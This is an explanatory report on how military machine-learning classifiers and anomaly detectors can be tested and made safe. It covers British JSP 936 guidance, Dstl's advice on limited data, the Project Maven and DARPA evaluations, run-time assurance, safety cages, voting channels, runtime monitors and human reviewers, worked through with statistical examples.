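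The approval needed depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. The top-level organisation responsible for a project can approve minor and moderate risks, while major risks need department-level oversight. The most serious go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all the major organisations have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

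The directive calls itself in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook on designing and assuring systems, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But applying JSP 936 still poses practical challenges, which are the subject of a paper by Cockburn and Farrow listed on Pulse Augur in June 2026.

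NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, don't distinguish between the two kinds of learning either. Under these principles, AI systems should have well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout their lives. The alliance's revised AI strategy of 2024 called for shared testing arrangements, and JSP 936 reports that a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The principles are useful for cooperation because every ally can accept them, but they don't specify how many labelled examples a tester needs.

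### Are supervised methods the most accurate?

Dstl's beginner's guide to machine learning states that supervised methods "obtain the most accurate results" because labels mark what is and isn't of interest, but it gives no data to support this. The comparisons of intrusion detectors support the claim for known threats but not for new ones, and in ADBench an unsupervised method did best on some kinds of anomaly. It would be safer to say that supervised methods are usually the most accurate when the labels are correct, plentiful and typical of what the system will meet.

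Military developers often can't meet those conditions. Dstl's *Machine Learning with Limited Data* (2020) explains that defence is typically interested in rare events, while deep neural networks usually need thousands of examples per class. Older methods need hundreds, and can do better than deep networks when data are scarce. Dstl's main advice is to collect and label more data if possible. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the developers have:

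| Available data | Approaches Dstl suggests |
|---|---|
| Many examples, mostly labelled | Deep learning |
| Many examples, mostly unlabelled | Semi-supervised, unsupervised or self-supervised learning, or *active learning* |
| Few examples, mostly labelled | Older machine-learning methods, *few-shot learning*, or models that include human knowledge |
| Few examples, mostly unlabelled | Label them by hand, or use *zero-shot learning* if there is nothing to label |

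In active learning, the program selects which examples a person should label next. In few-shot learning, a model trains on many similar tasks until it can learn a new class from a handful of examples. In 2020 the best models could sort images into five new classes with about 80% accuracy from five examples of each, and about 60% from one. Zero-shot learning uses a description, such as "a vehicle with tracks and a gun", instead of examples. Dstl rated few-shot learning at 3 and zero-shot learning at 2 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in real operations. Foundation models have reduced the need for training labels since then.

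None of these methods reduces the number of labels needed for testing. Suppose a navy has ten photographs of an enemy vessel and trains a classifier on five, and the classifier then identifies the other five correctly. The navy can claim with 95% confidence only that the classifier gets at least 55% of such photographs right.

### Requirements without labels

Labels specify part of a system's requirements because they give the right answers. Without labels, engineers specify requirements through other choices. If they include a fishing fleet's night-time tracks in a detector's training data, they are in effect specifying that those tracks are normal. The measurements they choose determine which differences the detector can pick up, and the threshold they set determines how many alarms the operator has to handle.

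These choices look like technical settings, so they are easy to overlook. An assessor should ask the engineers to write down the reason for each one and have someone who understands smuggling review it. Dstl's assurance guide also recommends stating what a system should always or never do, which is easier than describing all acceptable behaviour. For example, engineers can test a requirement that the detector never flag more than 1% of ordinary vessels, but a requirement that it find suspicious vessels doesn't define what counts as suspicious.

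Dstl divides inputs into four domains to decide what to test. The failure and adversarial domains lie within the operational domain, which lies within the input domain.

| Domain | What it contains | Ship classifier | Track detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Anything the software can accept | A photograph of a cat | A ship travelling at 900 knots |
| Operational | Inputs to expect in use | Ships in clear air and haze | Ferries, yachts and smugglers |
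| Failure | Inputs to expect when other equipment fails | A picture taken through a cracked lens | A position that jumps because a receiver is faulty |
| Adversarial | Inputs to expect during a deliberate attack | A hull painted to mislead the camera | A false position broadcast by a smuggler |

A random sample of the station's photographs will contain few cracked lenses and probably no painted hulls, so the engineers have to test those cases separately. The detector's data can belong to either of two domains, because a sudden jump in position could come from a broken receiver or from a smuggler hiding his route, and the track alone may not show which. Before they count false alarms, the engineers must decide whether flagging a broken receiver is an error.

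### Secret data and operations nobody can rehearse

*A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 paper by Pearson and two co-authors, from Dstl, IBM and Cranfield, already called for more defence-relevant data. Secrecy worsens the shortage of pictures of enemy equipment. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and combining many items can raise the classification further. Fewer people can then check the labels, and allies may not be able to test the model on their own images.

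Opponents also change their equipment and tactics, sometimes because they have learned how a detector works. Under the US manual, programmes should therefore measure performance again after fielding, as threats and sensors change. For a supervised model, this means collecting new labels, perhaps during a conflict. Earlier measurements of the track detector's detection rate may also be out of date.

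Some operations are too dangerous or too rare to rehearse, so testers use simulations. JSP 936 asks developers to check that artificial data is realistic in the details the model uses, because these may include details that a person ignores. For example, a simulated attack boat might look convincing to an officer but leave a wake that no real boat produces.

Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare, because even a large number of simulated tests doesn't show how well the simulator matches reality. If a detector catches the boat in all of 1,000 simulated attacks, its miss rate in the simulator is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If testers then repeat ten randomly chosen attacks with real boats and get the same results, the simulator could still disagree with reality in up to 26% of cases at the same confidence level. The limit on the real miss rate is therefore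 also about 26%, which the ten live runs would have supported without the simulation.

### A tank finder and a network alarm

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known use of supervised object recognition, uses models trained on labelled images to find objects in drone and satellite pictures. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose figure could fall below 30% in snow.

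These figures come from the press rather than a published test report, so outsiders can't check how many images the soldiers used or how anyone established the right answers. They also leave out the false alarm rate, and a detection rate means little without it. Like the Air Force's experimental missile detector, Maven did much worse in some conditions than in others.

The military used such software anyway. US Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that it had helped find targets for air strikes in February 2024, with people checking its suggestions. Commanders evidently considered it good enough as an aid, but the published figures don't include a pass mark. Under the British principle of performing at least as well as the existing method, the software's score of 60% against the soldiers' 84% would rule it out as a replacement for them.

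For detectors that learn what is normal, the best-documented defence test is much older. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes a test for the Pentagon's research agency on a simulated government network. The organisers supplied two weeks of traffic without attacks, from which anomaly detectors could learn, and a week with labelled attacks, then tested the entrants on two further weeks. They launched all the attacks themselves, more than 200 of 58 types across the exercise, so they knew what the detectors should have found.

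The entrants included both anomaly detectors and systems that looked for known attack patterns. False alarms were low, at fewer than ten a day, but the systems were poor at detecting new and stealthy attacks, and every system missed ten of the 58 attack types completely. This was a research exercise, so no commander had to decide whether any system was good enough to use.

Later work cast doubt on even these results. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the organisers hadn't shown that their artificial traffic resembled real traffic, which makes the false alarm figures hard to apply elsewhere. Mahoney and Chan (2003) found that one technical field in much of the hostile traffic held values that never appeared in the attack-free training data. An unsupervised detector, like a supervised one, could therefore score well by using a shortcut, in this case by responding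 to a side effect of how the organisers had built the simulation.

More recent results from systems in service are harder to find. JSP 936 requires British defence organisations to send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. But neither JSP 936 nor the American manual requires anyone to publish the test scores.

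## Can system design make up for what the learning method cannot guarantee?

When engineers can't establish how often a learned model is wrong, they can sometimes design the rest of the system so that the model's errors do little harm. They then have to prove that the surrounding parts limit the harm, which helps only if those parts are easier to check than the model.

### A conventional checker with a safe fallback

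Since 2014, many F-16 fighters have carried a system that compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The system is conventional software with no machine learning, and it protects against human failures, such as a pilot losing consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. The same design can also protect against a neural network's mistakes.

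*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general design, in which a monitor watches the vehicle's state and the main controller's commands, and a backup controller replaces or changes those commands when necessary. Engineers build both parts to work with any main controller, so it doesn't matter whether a learned controller was trained with labels.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a newer version on a modified F-16. It needs a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves, a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight, and a number that stays at or above zero while the aircraft is safe. If the aircraft must stay above 1,000 metres, that number is its altitude minus 1,000. In flight, the software does the following:

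1. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the backup manoeuvre began now.
2. It finds the smallest margin along that path. If the aircraft would sink to 1,150 metres before levelling out, the margin is 150 metres.
3. It checks that the path ends in a condition that the backup manoeuvre can maintain indefinitely.
4. As the margin shrinks, it blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre, which can take over completely.

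A theorem guarantees that the backup manoeuvre will keep the aircraft safe if it starts in a safe state and moves as the model predicts. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within its limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. Fourteen successes alone support only the claim that the failure rate is below 19% per scenario, so most of the assurance has to come from the theorem and the accuracy of the model. A human pilot flew the aircraft, so the flights did not test the system with a learned controller.

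With this design, engineers have to prove the safety of the monitor and the fallback instead of the learned component. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), IEC 61508 lets engineers treat a learned component as unrelated to safety if a sufficiently independent monitor protects the system from it. The monitor must then meet the safety level originally assigned to the learned component. Engineers have to show that the monitor detects danger in time, that the fallback works from every state in which it may take over, and that no single fault can disable both the monitor and the learned component.

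The coastal station can use conventional checks for part of this job. A light meter can detect daylight, a visibility sensor can detect haze, and radar can measure the ship's distance. If the conditions fall outside the classifier's operational design domain, the system marks the ship as unknown and refers it to the operator. But these checks would not flag a sailing yacht one kilometre away on a clear morning, even though the classifier has no class for sailing yachts.

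The station also has an easy fallback, because asking the operator only causes a delay. A weapon that must respond to an approaching boat may have no safe fallback, since either firing or waiting could kill people.

### The safety cage

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), the European space guidance, recommends a similar design called a *safety cage*, a set of rules meant to block every path to a catastrophic state. Engineers first list how the learned part could fail and how each failure would affect the mission. For each serious failure, they define a condition in which there is still time to prevent disaster, and an intervention that keeps the system in that condition. An intervention can block an action or force one. For example, a rule can reject any command that would raise the pressure in a propulsion pipe above the pipe's limit.

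In the handbook's example, a network estimates a lunar lander's distance from the surface. The lander crashes if its engines fire too late but mostly wastes fuel if they fire too early, so the cage should mainly prevent late firing. A conventional algorithm, probably less precise, estimates the same distance in parallel. If the two estimates differ, a set of rules decides between them and gives the conventional one more weight as the lander nears the ground.

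In another example, a network estimates the distance between two spacecraft that are about to meet. A *Kalman filter*, a conventional method that combines measurements with a model of motion, calculates a range that should contain the true distance, and the system raises an alarm if the network's estimate falls outside it. Suppose the range is 40 to 60 metres. If the true distance is in that range, no estimate that passes the check can be wrong by more than 20 metres, however bad the network is. The check limits the size of the errors but not their frequency. Because this limit depends on the filter's range, engineers have to assure the range instead of the network.

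A cage of this kind works better for quantities such as distance or pressure than for categories such as ship class. Radar can show that a 250-metre ship isn't a fishing boat, but if the classifier mistakes a patrol boat for a ferry of the same size, a simple range check won't catch the error.

ECSS warns that a cage can be so tight that the learned part becomes useless, or so loose that dangerous outputs get through. Switching to the backup can also take the system through unsafe states on the way to a safe one. The handbook advises "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", to avoid adding new failure modes.

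### Channels that vote

Engineers can also run several models or sensors and accept the majority's answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calculates that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%, which is the chance that at least three of the five are right.

The result changes if the sensors share a weakness. Suppose 5% of objects are of a kind missing from all the training data, so every sensor misses them. Each sensor can still detect 90% of objects overall by detecting 94.7% of the rest. The majority then detects 94.9% of all objects, and adding sensors cannot raise this above 95%. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives the general limit. No voting method can correct an error that every version of the detector makes, so the system's reliability cannot exceed the share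 of objects that at least one version gets right.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe a 1984 test of whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. The programs then ran on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but in some cases eight programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the chance of this happening even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a billion.

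Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately. Learned models can also fail together because they share training images or a foundation model. Engineers who rely on voting therefore have to measure how often the channels fail on the same inputs, which requires knowing the correct answer for each input.

### An unsupervised monitor for a supervised classifier

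Conventional checks can't recognise an unfamiliar kind of ship, so developers often add a learned *runtime monitor*, which checks a model's inputs or outputs during use and can trigger a fallback. The monitor is typically an anomaly detector trained on the classifier's training photographs without their labels.

Suppose that 5% of the station's photographs lie outside the classifier's operational design domain. The classifier gets 1% of the photographs inside the domain wrong and 50% of those outside it. The monitor rejects 90% of the outside photographs and 5% of the inside ones, and sends them to a person. For every 10,000 photographs, this gives:

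| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Classifier's errors | 95 | 250 | 345 |
| Sent to a person | 475 | 450 | 925 |
| Errors the monitor lets through | 90 | 25 | 115 |

The share of photographs with an undetected error falls from 3.45% to 1.15%, and a person has to look at 9.25% of all photographs. Most of the remaining errors are inside the domain, because a monitor that detects only unusual photographs does not catch the classifier's errors on familiar-looking ones.

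The engineers can establish the classifier's 1% error rate from labelled photographs and limit the monitor's false alarms to 5% by calibrating it on ordinary photographs. The monitor's 90% is much harder to support because it is a detection rate, as in the case of smugglers. If the monitor actually rejects only half of the outside photographs, 2.15% of all photographs end up with an undetected error.

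The safety claim therefore rests on the component that is harder to test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends keeping machine learning out of such monitors, because a monitor needs more assurance than the part it protects and learning may make its behaviour impossible to verify. If aviation applied the rule in IEC 61508, EASA's current limit for unsupervised learning would also restrict a monitor that uses it to level D, so the monitor couldn't take over the safety role of a classifier at level C.

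### How many real errors monitors catch

Many tests measure how well monitors recognise foreign inputs, but a safety engineer needs to know how many of the model's errors the monitors catch. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network detects objects rather than classifying images, but the engineer needs the same information.

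They trained it on 6,410 artificial images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It made an error on 20.2% of the test images. They then compared three monitors:

- A set of rules checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended approach.
- An unsupervised monitor rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges.
- A monitor of the network's internal features rejected values unlike those from correct detections in training, so building it required labels.

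| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected | Rejected although the network was right, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Unusual images | 20% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal features | 20% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| All three | 48% | 40.8% | 31.1% |

Rejecting 19% of images at random would catch about 19% of errors. The unsupervised monitor rejected 19% of images and caught 20% of errors, which is hardly better. The monitor built with labels caught about twice as many errors as it would have by rejecting the same number of images at random.

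Dario and colleagues also corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. In the thickest fog, the unsupervised monitor caught 96% of errors, but only by rejecting 95% of all images, including many that the network handled correctly. With medium "frosted" blur, it caught 16% of errors and rejected 19% of images, slightly worse than rejecting images at random. Under the strongest noise, the monitor of internal features caught only 6% of errors, while the unsupervised monitor rejected every image.

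An engineer may want a landing aid to switch itself off in thick fog, so rejecting nearly every image can be the right response. Doing so shows that the monitor can detect fog, but not that it can identify the images the network will get wrong. The unsupervised monitor was deliberately simple, and a better one might catch more errors. But Dario and colleagues conclude that adding monitors still makes the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

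Training a monitor with labelled data doesn't ensure that it works well either. In a driving test reported in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), two kinds of learned monitor meant to catch misperceptions improved safety no more than a random monitor did.

### Why the monitor and the classifier fail together

Undetected errors could exceed 1.15%, because that figure depends on the classifier getting half of the outside photographs wrong whether or not the monitor rejects them. The photographs that get past the monitor are the ones that look most like the training data, so the classifier may assign them to a familiar class with high confidence. For example, a yacht under motor with its sails down could look enough like a fishing boat for the monitor to accept it and the classifier to mislabel it. If the classifier gets all 50 of the missed outside photographs wrong,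 undetected errors rise to 1.40%.

The difference is small only because the example assumes the monitor misses just 50 outside photographs. If the monitor missed 250 and the classifier got all of them wrong, the total would be 3.40%, almost the same as with no monitor.

A monitor that uses the classifier's own features is especially likely to share its weaknesses. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) examines whether such features reveal errors that the classifier's confidence misses. It notes that detectors built for foreign inputs consistently predict the classifier's mistakes less well than its highest class probability does. In the paper's own experiments, comparing an image with training images of the predicted class, instead of with all training images, improved a feature-based score by 5.6 percentage points of area under the ROC curve. Combining the score with the classifier's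 confidence reduced this gain to about 0.2 points, because the two signals mostly carried the same information.

Shin and Kim then built a monitor that uses only the variation left after removing the main patterns in the features. Combined with the classifier's confidence, it did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions. The gains were largest for weak classifiers and natural changes in the images. So a second signal can help, but engineers have to check how much it adds.

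A monitor is more helpful if it uses a different source of information from the model it checks. A radar that measures a ship's length won't fail because of a dirty camera lens, although heavy rain could still affect both. Developers can also train the monitor on the model's known errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does this with labelled cases in which an object detector missed a person. Such a monitor targets the errors that matter, but it needs examples of them and may not recognise new kinds.

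### Finding out what the system misses

Investigating only the alarms can't reveal missed threats. In the station's example month, the track anomaly detector flagged 108 of 10,000 tracks. Eight of those belonged to smugglers, and the detector missed two other smugglers. If it had missed 72, its detection rate would have been 10% instead of 80%, but the record of alarms would have been the same.

The engineers therefore have to investigate a random sample of the vessels that raised no alarm, which takes many inspections when threats are rare. If inspectors search 300 of the 9,892 unflagged vessels and find no smugglers, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged vessels were smuggling. That could still be as many as 98 smugglers, so the month's detection rate could be as low as 8%.

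Sampling works much better for the ship classifier, because people can label photographs easily and errors are more common. If the station labels 3,000 randomly chosen photographs that the monitor accepted and finds 38 errors, it can claim an error rate below about 1.7% among accepted photographs. This figure covers the classifier and monitor working together, so the engineers don't have to assume that the two fail independently.

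With a limited budget, the engineers can inspect some groups more often than others, as long as they choose randomly within each group and record the chance of selection. They might search one in five of the 1,000 unflagged vessels with the highest anomaly scores and one in a hundred of the rest. Each smuggler found then counts as five in the first group and as a hundred in the second. The estimated number of smugglers among the unflagged vessels is correct on average, but a single find in the second group raises it by a hundred.

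Active learning selects the most informative cases for labelling, such as tracks just below the alarm threshold or photographs on which two classifiers disagree. Labelling these can improve the next model more than labelling easy cases, but a smuggler with a perfectly ordinary track would never be among them, so the station still needs a separate random sample to measure performance.

For threats too rare to find by sampling, the station can use staged runs, but an independent team should plan them. If the detector's engineers choose the routes, they will tend to stage the behaviour they designed it to find. The team should keep its plans secret from the engineers and operators and record every run, so that runs nobody at the station notices still count as misses. Such runs can test the whole system, including the operator's response.

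### The person who receives the doubtful cases

ECSS lists a person with a veto as one possible part of a safety cage, for use when the risk is high and no other tool is available. The safety claim then depends partly on how accurate that person is. In the example, the monitor sends 925 of every 10,000 photographs to a reviewer, which takes more than 15 hours at a minute each. If the reviewer gets 10% of them wrong, that adds about 93 errors to the 115 that the monitor let through, and the total error rate is 2.08% instead of 1.15%. If the reviewer gets a quarter wrong, the total is about 3.45%, no better than the classifier alone.

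A person reviewing the photographs that the monitor rejects could easily trust the classifier too much. The classifier is right on about three quarters of these photographs, so accepting its answer will usually seem justified. But a reviewer who always accepts it brings back all the errors that the monitor caught.

The anomaly detector's operator may stop taking its alarms seriously. At the base rate in the earlier example, fewer than 1% of alarms are real, so an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time. If the detector has a 90% detection rate but the operator acts on only half of the real alarms, the detection rate of the whole system falls to 45%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that recovery actions that trigger too often reduce confidence in the system, and that overzealous guards can make the wider system unsafe.

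How strongly operators react in these ways depends on the people, their workload and what the screen shows, so the station has to measure it. The engineers can mix 200 photographs that the classifier got wrong, but whose correct labels they know, into the ordinary queue. They show the classifier's answer with a random half and hide it with the rest. If reviewers are right on 85 of the 100 without the answer but only 60 of the 100 with it, showing the answer does harm in these cases. The engineers can then have reviewers give their own answer before they see the classifier's.

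The detector's staged runs can also measure the operator's response. Suppose an independent team makes 30 runs, the detector flags 27, and the operator sends a patrol boat after 18 of those. The detector flags 90% of the runs, but the station responds to only 60%. Because there are only 30 runs, the most the engineers can claim with 95% confidence is that the station responds to at least 43% of such threats.
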